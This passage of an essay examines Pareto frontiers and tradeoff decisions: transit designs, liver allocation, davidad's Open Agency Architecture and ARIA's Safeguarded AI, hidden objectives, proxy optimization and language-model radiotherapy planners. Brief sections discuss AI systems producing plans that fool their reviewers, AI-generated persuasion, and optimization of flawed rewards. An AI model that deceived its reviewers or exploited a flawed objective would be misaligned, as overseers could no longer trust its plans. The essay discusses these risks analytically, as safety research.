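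One configuration ranks every candidate in the country by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. Suppose, using invented figures, that one patient has an urgency score of 35 and is 800 kilometres away, and another has a score of 30 and is 100 kilometres away. If the penalty is one point per 100 kilometres, their totals are 27 and 29, and the nearer patient gets the liver. Halving the penalty changes the totals to 31 and 29.5, so the sicker patient gets it instead.

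For each configuration, the researchers recorded total deaths, how much access varied between regions, how far livers travelled, and how transplants were spread across severity levels. Their plots of the tradeoffs showed which configurations were dominated by others, and the researchers left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

Any group making this choice could face the same difficulties as the transit committee, since regions that would lose livers may rank the policies differently from regions that would gain them. But the plots let the group argue about deaths and regional differences instead of points per kilometre. The group also settles the tradeoff before anyone knows which patients it will affect.

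### The Open Agency Architecture

People also disagree about how AI systems should behave. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls balancing their preferences fundamentally unsolvable, but notes that many institutions accept voting as a way to manage disagreement. It suggests combining multi-objective techniques with social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions.

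One detailed proposal came in December 2022 from davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. (The name is a pseudonym of the researcher David Dalrymple.) In outline, the part that deals with tradeoffs works like this:

1. Human representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation.
2. AI services help people build a formal model of the world and express their wishes in its language.
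3. Reinforcement learning finds policies that do well under various weightings of those wishes.
4. A *bargaining solver* calculates how much utility each policy would give each stakeholder, and selects a Pareto-optimal compromise.
5. The stakeholders read reports on that policy and on what would happen without it, then decide, for example by a weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it.

Step 3 produces something like a frontier, but the system then chooses from it. The vote in step 5 gives people less control than it seems to. All three members of the transit committee prefer A, C and D to the existing buses, so they would unanimously approve whichever one the solver proposed. They would need to see the alternatives to have a say in which design the city builds.

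The solver also needs a model of what each stakeholder values, unlike software that minimizes cost and journey time. davidad proposed testing the stakeholders' stated wishes with AI services that search for outcomes that satisfy every wish but that people would strongly disapprove of. This could reveal important omissions, but the services would need a model of human disapproval, which is the kind of knowledge *Thoughts on Human Models* warns about.

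Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, describe the proposal as using a political bargain instead of fully solving the problem of specifying what people want. They ask who the stakeholders would be (candidates include countries, religions, companies and future generations), how to weight them, and how to measure what each would gain or lose. The answers are inputs to the solver, so people have to settle these questions before it can run.

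In May 2023, the AI Objectives Institute published a plan, which davidad helped write, for a simpler prototype. Software would first list the Pareto-optimal decisions, or a representative subset, then use Nash bargaining to set the probability of choosing each one. To provide utilities, people would tell the software which features of a decision they care about. The software would propose a measure for each feature, and people would adjust the weights with sliders while watching the ranking change. The frontier is therefore a step in the calculation, and people set weights for themselves instead of for the whole city.

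The institute mentions "Random Dictator" as a fallback, in which a randomly picked stakeholder chooses. For the transit committee, this gives designs A, C and D a one-in-three chance each. With the utilities above, any other lottery over these designs would make at least one member worse off, so bargaining would leave the committee with the same lottery.

### Safeguarded AI

In 2024, davidad added a note to the draft saying that a later programme, Safeguarded AI, had made most of it out of date. The programme has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Its original plan, described in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was to build a "gatekeeper" that keeps an AI system within agreed limits. People would specify, for instance, the highest acceptable probability that the system injures someone, and software would check evidence that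 the system met that limit.

One strand of the programme, sociotechnical integration, was to develop ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications, and to decide whether each system should go ahead. Researchers could suggest bargaining solutions to help these groups. Setting the limits first gives people more control than voting on one finished policy. But they might set the limits without knowing what benefits they would give up, like a finance department that imposes a £5 billion ceiling before seeing design C. A frontier of risk against performance would show them whether a slightly looser limit would bring a large benefit.

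In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would instead concentrate on general tools, because AI had advanced faster than expected. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand and moved its £18 million to those tools. Dalrymple had intended the deliberating groups to use safety guarantees from the cancelled strand, so they lost that planned source of information.

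The work on group decisions continues. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. Her May 2026 plan, in *Safeguarded AI*, keeps both deliberation and bargaining, and includes the question of how to combine preferences when information about them is incomplete. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page reported funding for six sociotechnical teams. These teams are part of the tooling area, where ARIA has since said the pivot leaves contracts, funding and objectives unchanged.

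### Agreeing on what is acceptable

One of these teams, led by the computer scientist Markus Brill, studies how to combine people's views on acceptable risk. In September 2026, Brill and other members of the team contributed to a proposal by Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, for a group to agree on a set of acceptable options and leave the final choice to a later step. Each person gives every option a utility and says which options are acceptable. This divides the work differently from the other approaches:

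| Approach | People's first task | Software's task | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver study | Researchers choose the policies and outcomes to simulate | Simulate the policies | The policy community chooses a policy |
| Open Agency Architecture | Representatives set the agenda, and stakeholders state their wishes | Select one policy by bargaining | Stakeholders accept or reject it |
| Safeguarded AI | Stakeholders set acceptable risks | Check that a system stays within them | Stakeholders decide whether to deploy it |
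| Collective consent | Everyone rates the options and marks the acceptable ones | Remove options that fail the group's rules | Someone chooses from what remains |

Dong and colleagues give three reasons for removing an option: too few people accept it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. For the second, they propose letting a group of people block an option if none of them accepts it and all of them prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. The larger the group, the smaller the share it needs. For example, one person out of three can block an option only if they prefer more than two-thirds of the whole list to it.

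Suppose the transit committee puts B back on the list. Finance now ranks the designs A, B, C, D, transport ranks them C, D, B, A, and business ranks them D, A, B, C. Each member finds only their last choice unacceptable, and can block it because they prefer three-quarters of the list to it. Finance blocks D, transport blocks A and business blocks C. Only B remains, an unsupported design that is nobody's first choice.

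Without B, each member prefers exactly two-thirds of the list to their last choice, which is not enough to block it, so all three designs pass. Whoever decides whether to include B therefore also decides whether a single member has a veto.

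## When objectives are missing, mismeasured or not yet formed

Whether a mayor or a committee chooses the design, the choice depends on the planners' figures. Planners sometimes leave out a quantity on purpose, but they can also forget one that matters or use a measure that doesn't track what people care about. The people choosing may also not yet know what they want.

### A forgotten objective

Suppose the planners never counted the homes that each design would demolish:

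| Design | Cost (£ billion) | Mean journey (minutes) | Homes demolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| B | 4 | 44 | 300 |
| C | 6 | 30 | 1,200 |
| D | 9 | 26 | 900 |
| E | 7 | 34 | 150 |

C is still £1 billion cheaper than E and four minutes faster, but it demolishes 1,050 more homes, so it no longer dominates E and all five designs are on the frontier. E even has the best weighted sum of the five if the council values a minute saved at £400 million and a home spared at £3 million.

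The number of homes demolished is a *hidden objective*, meaning something the decision maker cares about but the optimization does not include. The planners can't repair the omission by reporting demolitions only for the four designs that survived the original filter. Among those, the only designs faster than 44 minutes demolish 900 and 1,200 homes, so the council would conclude that a fast system requires clearing whole neighbourhoods. The filter removed design E, which takes 34 minutes and demolishes 150 homes.

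### When the search uses up what nobody measured

E at least existed before the planners discarded it. When software builds its own options, it may never produce one like E. Suppose the city divides a fixed budget among faster trains, more frequent trains and noise barriers, with shares x₁, x₂ and x₃. No share can be negative, and

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.

The planners forget about noise and ask the software to maximize only x₁ and x₂. If a plan spends anything on barriers, moving that money to faster trains raises x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged, so the new plan dominates the old one. Every plan on the frontier therefore has x₃ = 0. The council can choose any balance between speed and frequency, but none of its options include noise barriers for residents.

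How much this matters depends on what the council values. Suppose its satisfaction is √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃, so the first money spent on each item does the most good. An equal three-way split scores 1.73, but the best plan on the frontier scores 1.41. If the city already splits its budget equally, every plan on the frontier would make things worse. The filter would also remove the existing split from the list, because spending half on each kind of train improvement dominates it.

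Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person gives a robot an incomplete objective and the robot optimizes it. They assume that:

- The person cares about several attributes of the world. The person's utility is continuous and strictly increases with each attribute.
- A state of the world is feasible if a continuous cost function stays within a limit. Cost also strictly increases with each attribute, so more of one eventually means less of another.
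- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's objective is continuous and strictly increases with the attributes it includes, but it omits at least one.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. The proof uses the same swap as the barrier example. The robot has a single objective, but the swap also works for dominance, so under these assumptions every option on a frontier has the omitted attributes at their lowest values.

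The second theorem, which concerns how bad the outcome can be, needs a further condition called compactness, which means that for any level of utility, the affordable states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something unaffordable or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility arbitrarily low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

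They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but optimize only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. As the site optimizes the two attributes, total utility rises at first, then falls below its starting point. The same happens with any other pair. A balanced site could score 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. Maximizing only two gives about 7.1 on each, or 14.1 in total, if the others stop at zero.

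Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness and beauty but maximize only happiness. If they start with 2 of each, they end up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so the total rises slightly from 4. If they start with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although optimizing the wrong objective can do harm in those cases too.

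Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state that puts it at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition and the first theorem, optimizing the incomplete objective will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. Every option on a frontier is then worse than doing nothing, as in the barrier example. A council should therefore see the existing system beside the new designs, even when a new design dominates it.

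These assumptions don't fit the five transit designs. Design A demolishes the fewest homes, yet it was on the original frontier because it is also the cheapest. The swap argument requires that people can always give up a little of the omitted attribute to gain a little of a measured one. That is much closer to true when software can move a railway line a few metres at a time. The software will route the line through a row of houses whenever the straighter path saves money or travel time.

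### Measures that come apart from their purpose

Neth describes several ways in which a proxy, a simplified stand-in for what people value, can differ from what they actually value. It may leave something out, combine the right quantities with the wrong weights, or measure something that is only correlated with what matters. Computing a frontier avoids the wrong weights because nobody has to set any before people choose, but the frontier can still omit something people value or measure it poorly.

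As with surrogates, even random errors become misleading, because the search favours options that the errors make look better than they are. Suppose the true journey times of designs costing £6 billion have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and the simulation adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. If both follow a normal distribution, then on average half of any design's measured lead over the mean is error.

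| Designs searched | Measured lead of the best design | True lead, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 10,000 | 16.3 minutes | 8.2 minutes |

The larger search finds a better design, but it overstates its benefit by about 8 minutes instead of 3. A frontier repeats this selection at every level of cost, so the council would see figures that are too optimistic throughout.

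When a measure is systematically flawed, searching harder can make the result worse. Suppose the planners' journey times count only time on the train. Removing half of design C's stations might save £1 billion and five minutes on the train but add twelve minutes of walking. The version with fewer stations would then dominate C on the planners' measures, although passengers would arrive seven minutes later. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Its research improves at first, but eventually its members publish many variations of the same paper. Neth adds that Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they trained AI systems on a simplified reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares the problem to one in economics, where an employer who can't fully observe an employee's work rewards what is measurable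 and gets something other than what they wanted.

Seeing several options helps people notice some of these errors, because a large random error usually affects one design and not its neighbours. If a £5.9 billion design takes 31 minutes and a £6 billion design takes 22, a councillor might well ask what the extra £100 million buys. But the filter also removes some of the evidence. An accurately simulated £6.1 billion design that takes 30 minutes would have made the 22-minute figure look odd, but the filter removes it because the error makes the £6 billion design look both cheaper and faster.

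Comparing options is less useful when they all share a flaw. If every design on the frontier has few stations, none of them stands out. The council could still notice that measured journeys get faster as the number of stations falls, if it saw the designs as well as their scores. It could not see that trend from a single recommended design.

### What people forget to list

The obvious way to avoid hidden objectives is to ask people what they care about. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how well this works with students on MBA (business administration) courses at eight American universities. The students imagined that they were choosing a business school again, and listed every objective that mattered to them. They then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones, marked which of these matched their own list, and ranked their top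 ten. These are the results for the 62 students who completed the task correctly:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Objectives listed without help | 7.4 on average |
| Objectives ticked on the master list | 13.6 on average |
| Ticked but missing from the student's own list | 7.6 on average |
| Missing objectives among the student's top ten | 4.0 on average |
| Students who missed at least one of their top five | 71% |
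| Students who missed their most important objective | 10% |

All of these students had made this decision in real life. Bond and colleagues ran two more studies, one with students who were choosing a summer internship at the time. Across the three studies, people left out nearly half of the objectives they later called relevant, and rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. The researchers found the same pattern when they interviewed 12 executives for a case study at a large technology company.

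A ready-made list may encourage people to tick things that hardly matter to them, so 7.6 probably overstates how many objectives the students had forgotten. This explains the top-five result less convincingly, because the students had to rank those objectives above others they had thought of themselves. If the mayor is like these students, planners who ask for her objectives and start computing will probably miss something she considers important.

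*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) identifies two reasons people miss objectives. They don't consider a broad enough range, and they don't think deeply enough about each part of the range they do consider. In the experiments, people listed more objectives, of the same quality, when they saw the names of categories. Challenging them to do better and warning them that they had missed important objectives also helped. Planners could do either in an afternoon. They could ask the mayor about money, passengers, residents and the environment in turn, then tell her that most people forget something important and ask her to try again. This only takes her time before the search, but it can't reveal an objective she hasn't formed yet.

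### Preferences made while choosing

The business students may have had all their objectives from the start and failed to recall them. In *The construction of preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic makes the stronger claim that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them. The main evidence comes from *preference reversals*, where two equivalent ways of asking give opposite answers.

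Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of these studies on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets, then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, otherwise losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, otherwise losing 5

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other one. The researchers think this happens because people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds.

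Preferences can reverse even when no risk is involved. Slovic describes an experiment that offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Neither offer dominates, because one is sooner and the other is larger. When asked to choose, 74% took the earlier payment, but when asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept instead of each payment, 75% put a higher value on the later one.

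The same thing could happen with transit designs. A council might prefer A to C when asked to choose, but name a price that makes C better when asked how much a minute is worth. A priori and a posteriori methods would then lead to different systems for the same council and designs. If Slovic is right, neither method uncovers an existing preference. The case for showing a frontier is then that the council forms its preferences while looking at real costs and journey times. But the way planners present the frontier will also shape those preferences.

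The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the reversals disappear by designing experiments to deal with thirteen possible objections, including that people might behave oddly because psychologists were running the experiment, but the reversals remained. Other economists later eliminated them in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistent choices. Radiotherapy specialists, who make similar choices every week, may therefore have more stable preferences than a council that chooses one transit system in a generation.

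These results don't show that people construct all their preferences from nothing. The two casino bets were equally valuable on average, and we would expect people to be inconsistent about close calls. A council that cares only about cost and time will prefer C to E however the planners ask. Construction matters most for choices between options like A and C, which are the choices a frontier leaves to people.

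Constructed preferences may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but returned to where they had started within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A council might come to value speed more while it debates design C, then go back to its old view. A second vote a week later would be an easy way to check. If software learned the council's weights from a single meeting, those weights could be out of date by the next one.

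### Inferring objectives from people's rankings

Some remedies take little of people's time, such as looking for unusual alternatives or studying past decisions. Others need people throughout the process, such as having software infer a hidden objective from how they rank options.

*Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* (Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Allmendinger, 2022) presents a method that pauses an evolutionary search several times to have the decision maker rank five options. After each ranking, it calculates how closely the ranking correlates with each measured quantity, including those the search has not been optimizing. It then continues the search using the quantities that best explain the ranking as objectives.

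Suppose the mayor ranks the transit designs E, A, B, D, C. The correlation between her ranking and the number of homes demolished is 0.93, while for cost it is 0.29. The method would correctly start to minimize demolitions. But the correlation for journey time is −0.51, as if she preferred slow journeys. Journey time is the only quantity in the table that can explain why she ranks E above A, because A is cheaper and demolishes fewer homes. Checking each quantity separately, as this version does, can therefore hide an objective the mayor cares about.

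Shavarani and colleagues tested the method on artificial problems with 4, 10 or 20 candidate objectives, only two of which mattered to a simulated decision maker. On one problem with 10 candidates, the method usually did almost as well as software given the right objectives from the start, but with 4 or 20 candidates it hardly helped. On a second family of problems, it did not significantly improve the final choice. A version that started with every candidate and dropped the irrelevant ones cut the number of calculations by up to 80%. The method could also discard an objective once the search had brought every option close to the best possible value for it, because that value no longer varied and so no longer explained the rankings.

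A later paper deals with this flaw and with decision makers who change their minds. Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, simulated people who ranked options nine times and whose preferences could shift at the third ranking. The software discarded old rankings when they seemed to conflict with new ones. These are the average utilities of the final options, where higher is better:

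| Version | Final utility |
|---|---|
| No detection | 0.871 |
| Detection with a fixed number of objectives | 0.880 or 0.883 |
| Detection that starts with every candidate and drops some | 0.886 or 0.893 |

The two figures come from two ways of judging which objectives matter. By the fourth ranking, the version that drops objectives had narrowed the list to about four objectives, including the two that mattered. But after eight rankings its best variant scored slightly lower than the version without detection (0.844 against 0.847), and it moved ahead only after the ninth. Nine rankings may be too many for real people, who also lack the fixed formula that the simulated decision makers used.

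A more basic limitation is that the software can discover a hidden objective only if that objective is among the measured candidates. If nobody has counted homes, for example, the software cannot discover that the mayor cares about them.

*Inverse multiobjective optimization* (Gebken and Peitz, 2019) works backwards from past decisions to the objectives that would make them optimal. The method needs records of people's choices but no further meetings. Nobody needs to have measured the objective, because the method can build one from simple mathematical functions of the design. But the user has to supply those functions, the number of objectives and, in the basic version, the weight given to each objective in every decision. A city that has forgotten an objective may not know how many it has, and if past councils forgot the same one, their decisions would not reflect it.

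### Different designs that are nearly as good

Software can also look just behind the frontier for options that score slightly worse but differ as much as possible in other ways. Engineers call this *modelling to generate alternatives*. In the budget example, every plan on the frontier has x₁ + x₂ = 1 and spends nothing on noise barriers. If the planners accept any plan with

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.9,

then x₃ can be as high as 0.1. With shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the council's satisfaction is 1.66, compared with 1.41 for the best plan on the frontier and 1.73 for the best possible plan. Giving up a tenth of what the planners measured recovers about three-quarters of what the council lost through the omission. The gain is this large because I assumed that the first money spent on barriers does the most good.

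The software won't choose noise barriers on its own, because spending money on them scores no better than leaving it unspent. The planners have to let barrier spending vary and search for plans that differ as much as possible from those already found. This works even if nobody has named noise as an objective, but only if the model includes barriers.

E costs 17% more than C and takes 13% longer, so the transit planners would have to accept designs up to 17% worse than one on the frontier to bring it back. A tolerance of 10% would still exclude it. Nobody can calculate the right tolerance in advance, because it depends on the missing objective. A generous tolerance also makes the list much longer and brings back decoys such as E. Councillors therefore need to see more than cost and time. On a map of the routes, somebody may notice that C runs through a neighbourhood and E goes around it.

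According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, several researchers have proposed limiting how hard AI systems optimize when their objectives may be wrong. Searching for near-optimal alternatives is a similar idea, but people decide whether an alternative is worth a somewhat worse result on the stated objective. They set how far alternatives may fall short of the optimum before the search begins and examine the results afterwards, so they don't have to take part in the search itself.

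### Looking for forgotten requirements

In *red-teaming*, people deliberately look for ways a plan could go wrong. Transit planners could ask people for the cheapest and fastest design that everyone would still reject. If someone proposes a line through the middle of a hospital, the planners have found a missing limit. They could also have the software minimize journey time alone and see what gets worse. Such extreme results reveal omissions that cause drastic harm more easily than those that cause slight harm, such as a little more noise on every street.

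davidad, in *A list of core AI safety problems*, proposes something similar for powerful AI systems. People would look at the simulated consequences of plans, but only to identify safety requirements that they had forgotten to specify. The system would optimize for the written specification and never for people's reactions. davidad argues that this removes the usual mechanism that leads systems to produce plans that fool their reviewers. Some of the weaker pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant describe would remain, because people would still correct the specification between runs.

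One reader objected that some catastrophes are extremely hard to specify, such as AI-generated persuasion that leaves people effectively insane. To check whether an argument misleads people, someone would need to know what those people really value. davidad replied that the system would argue only that its plan meets the specification, and that people would settle questions of value while drafting that specification. This moves the difficulty to the drafting stage but does not remove it. Reviewers may recognize that something is wrong without being able to turn it into a measurable objective, just as residents may struggle to define what gives a neighbourhood its character.

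Red-teaming is most useful before the main search, but people have to repeat it whenever the objectives change, since software may exploit a new measure in a new way.

### Revising the objectives

The most direct remedy is to change the objectives after people have seen a frontier and then recompute it, much as Edenhofer and Kowarsch describe for climate policy. If the planners kept the discarded transit designs, they would only need to count the homes affected by each one and filter again. If software generated the designs, they would need a new search, because the old one did not select for designs that spare homes.

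Some tools make such revisions difficult. ParetoChat keeps the objectives fixed, so a user who complains about demolitions can't use it to add homes as an objective. Ceyhan describes a method by Ghiani and colleagues, illustrated with local deliveries, in which users' feedback can change the objectives and the limits. Ceyhan also describes OR-Clarify, a 2026 benchmark that tests whether AI agents ask about missing information or silently make assumptions.

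Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give theoretical support for revising objectives. They first consider a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. In the budget example, it would keep spending a third on barriers and optimize only the rest. They then let the person update the objective at regular intervals. At each step, the robot trades between the attributes where extra resources would do the most and the least good, and holds the others constant. They prove that this process leads to the best possible outcome, given some further assumptions about the shapes of the utility and cost functions.

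Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters at every step. People who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth instead suggests optimizing the best available proxy, stopping when things seem to be getting worse, and then trying to build a better one. This only requires people to recognize whether things are improving, but they may not reach the best outcome, and things could get worse immediately.

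Revising a frontier has an advantage over both procedures, because the council can reject a bad design before anyone builds it. People also need to stay involved throughout, since each new frontier may reveal another omission or change what they want. But the council is judging predictions, and if the simulation never calculated noise, its results won't prompt anyone to ask about it. Residents may discover the problem only when the trains start running. The operator can then change the timetable within weeks, but it can't restore demolished homes.

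## When software makes the choice from the frontier

A council can take months to choose a transit system, but other tradeoffs come up too often or too quickly for that. Software that controls a machine has to choose a new option from the frontier every time it recalculates, and Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp point out that there is no time to ask a person. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff revise the plan while the patient lies on the treatment couch, and Jafar and Jia (2026) note in *Towards human-centric intelligent treatment planning for radiation therapy* that staff have only minutes to do it.

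Ordinary radiotherapy planning is slower, but hospitals do a lot of it. UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas produced 14,756 plans between 2021 and 2025, according to Maniscalco, Park and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration*. Half took more than 53 hours to get from the physician to the end of planning, and delays matter because tumours grow while patients wait.

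People also choose inconsistently. Maniscalco and colleagues cite a study in which 40 planners at one institution produced plans that scored from 80 to 136. In another, planners around the world made 125 plans for the same prostate patient. Their quality varied widely and had no meaningful link to the planners' experience or qualifications. The physicians in Müller and colleagues' study often preferred a dosimetrist's plan to the one they had made themselves with the sliders.

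Automated methods differ in how much information about people they use to replace that judgment.

### Geometric rules

A rule that always picks the knee point, where the frontier bends most sharply, uses no information about people's preferences. Finding that point takes only one more optimization than there are objectives, so the rule can be fast enough for a controller.

As on the transit frontier, the two ends of the frontier set an implied price, and that price changes with conditions. Suppose a heating controller trades fuel cost against how far a building falls below its target temperature. On a mild day, its options range from spending £1 and falling 4 degrees short to spending £3 and reaching the target. On a freezing day, the same range runs from £2 to £10. Under the knee-point rule, a degree of warmth is worth 50p on the mild day and £2 on the freezing day, whether or not the occupants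 think warmth is worth more in a frost.

Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp compare six methods in which an operator states a general preference between the objectives and the software uses it to make each choice from the frontier. The operator can change this preference while the machine is running. The software needs only two stages of optimization to turn the preference into a frontier option, however many objectives there are.

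### One choice for many patients

A hospital can similarly choose a tradeoff once, on a frontier, and apply it to every patient. Wheeler, West and colleagues (2024) tested this for prostate cancer in *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution*. An operator moves sliders on one patient's frontier, for example to spare the rectum while accepting a dose that fits the target less closely. The software stores the weights behind the chosen plan. For each new patient, it adjusts its dose goals to the anatomy while trying to keep the same balance.

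The software computes a plan for every combination of slider settings, so four sliders with four settings each require 256 plans. Doing this for each patient would be a lot of work, but the hospital only has to do it during calibration.

Staff at Velindre Cancer Centre in Cardiff, which developed the method, calibrated it for two other hospitals. They used ten past patients from each hospital and discussed priorities with its staff. They then made automated plans for 20 more patients per hospital. At each hospital, an oncologist and a dosimetrist compared these with the plans the patients had actually received, without knowing which was which. These are the oncologists' preferences:

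| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the automated plan | 18 | 13 |
| No preference | 0 | 6 |
| Preferred the original plan | 2 | 1 |
| Change in average rectum dose | −3.7 gray | −1.8 gray |

The chosen balance carried over to new patients fairly well. Wheeler and colleagues compared two calibrations, one of which spared the rectum much more. Switching between them changed the mean rectum dose by 7.4 gray for the patient whose frontier the operator had used to choose the calibrations, and by an average of 8.7 gray for nine others.

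These results don't show that one balance suits everybody. The automated plans were judged against manual plans, which may not have been on the frontier. A patient with an existing bowel disease might want more protection for the rectum than the standard calibration gives. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a comparison with navigation for each patient.

Calibration also let the hospitals reconsider their priorities. Both initially chose a balance close to their existing practice, although the sliders allowed lower rectum doses. After seeing the results, hospital A changed how it made manual plans, and rectum doses fell in those plans too.

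### Learning from past approvals

Software can also try to learn people's preferences from what they have approved before. In *Predicting treatment plan approval probability for high-dose-rate brachytherapy of cervical cancer* (2024), Gao, Gonzalez and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a physician would approve a plan for brachytherapy, which treats a tumour with a radioactive source inside the body. They had 248 approved plans from 63 patients but no rejected ones, because hospitals usually discard those.

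They therefore had to create their own examples of rejected plans. For the first stage of training, they took approved plans and made the doses worse. Later, they trained the approval network to tell real doses from those predicted by a second network. In a test on approved plans and copies with the doses changed by 20%, the approval network classified 70% correctly.

Even a perfect score on this kind of test would be little evidence that the network has learned to make tradeoffs. An approved plan is better in every respect than the copy it is compared with, so anyone can pick it without knowing how a physician weighs treating the tumour against sparing the bladder. To learn that, the network would need examples of plans that physicians turned down in favour of others on the frontier.

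Past plans may also contain less about a physician's preferences than expected. *Effects of model size and composition on quality of head‐and‐neck knowledge‐based plans* compares models trained on the past plans of two physicians. The doses they prescribed for healthy organs differed by 5 to 15 gray, but the plans made with the two models differed by 1.1 gray or less overall. Some of the same planners had worked for both physicians, which may partly explain why the plans were so similar. The study suggests training one large model on everybody's plans and having planners enter each physician's priorities by hand.

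Software can also learn preferences from what people say about the options. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn free-form comments into structured preferences. A conventional statistical model learns from these and guides the search for the next option to try. In the paper's tests, LILO beat older ways of learning preferences, especially when people gave little feedback.

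### Language models as stand-ins

Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, go further and let a language model choose. A person describes what they want in ordinary language, and the model picks from a list that may contain thousands of options. They tested two methods:

- In the weighting method, the model proposes a weight for each objective and the software finds the option with the best weighted sum. The model then criticizes that option and revises the weights.
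- In the tournament method, the model picks a favourite from each of 24 random batches of 32 options, then chooses among the favourites.

For each task, someone with relevant experience wrote the description and ranked a small number of the best options. Jovine and colleagues scored each method by how high its choice stood in that ranking. They also calculated how often a weighted sum with random weights would pick an option on the expert's list:

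| Task | Options | Options the expert ranked | Random weightings that pick one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam schedule | 4,938 | 11 | 0.15% |
| Flight, Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 | 0.25% |
| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Flight, Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 33.6% |

The weighting method did best when the last figure was high. A weighted sum can't express a strict requirement, such as a maximum price, because a good enough result on another measure can always make up for a higher price. When the researchers removed such requirements from the headphone description, that figure rose from 5.5% to 24.4% and the weighting method improved markedly. The tournament did well with both descriptions.

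However, a tournament may never consider the best option. Each of the 4,938 exam schedules has only about a 15% chance of being in one of the 24 batches. The chance that at least one of the expert's 11 schedules is in a batch is a little over 80%. The method is therefore more likely to find a good schedule than to find the expert's favourite.

Four other people also read the expert's description and chose from the options. Their best choices were very close to the expert's, but many of them picked something the expert had not ranked. The language models, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, more consistently picked options the expert had ranked, although both were far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

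This is encouraging, but it also shows how much a description leaves open. If people can read the same paragraph and want different schedules, a language model has to fill the gaps with assumptions about what people usually want. Those assumptions may suit the average person better than the paragraph's writer. The study had only one expert per task and four human comparisons, so it can't show how often this happens.

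### An autonomous radiotherapy planner

The system that Maniscalco and colleagues described in July 2026 turns a physician's instructions into a complete treatment plan. It uses the language model GPT-5.2 in several specialized roles, or agents:

1. A separate neural network, trained on 700 past patients, predicts the doses that a plan could achieve. An agent uses these to propose the initial objectives.
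2. One agent compares the doses with the physician's goals, while another examines images of the patient's anatomy and, once there is a plan, its doses.
3. A planning agent proposes changes to the objectives and their priorities, and a critic agent can reject them.
4. Another agent enters the changes into the hospital's planning software, which computes a new plan.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has made five plans.

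The system doesn't compute a frontier for anyone to choose from. A clinician can give feedback between rounds, but nobody did so in the study. The agents could consult notes from 20 earlier practice cases, in which they could see the plans those patients actually received.

The researchers tested the system on 60 past patients: 20 with brain tumours, 20 with lung cancer and 20 with prostate cancer. Half had received intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), here delivered from five to nine fixed directions. The other half had received volumetric modulated arc therapy (VMAT), in which the machine moves around the patient during treatment. Each plan's score was the percentage of dose criteria it met.

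| | Patients | Clinical plans | AI plans | AI score higher / equal / lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 85.2% | 89.8% | 35 / 13 / 12 |
| IMRT | 30 | 84.3% | 94.1% | 25 / 5 / 0 |
| VMAT | 30 | 86.1% | 85.6% | 10 / 8 / 12 |

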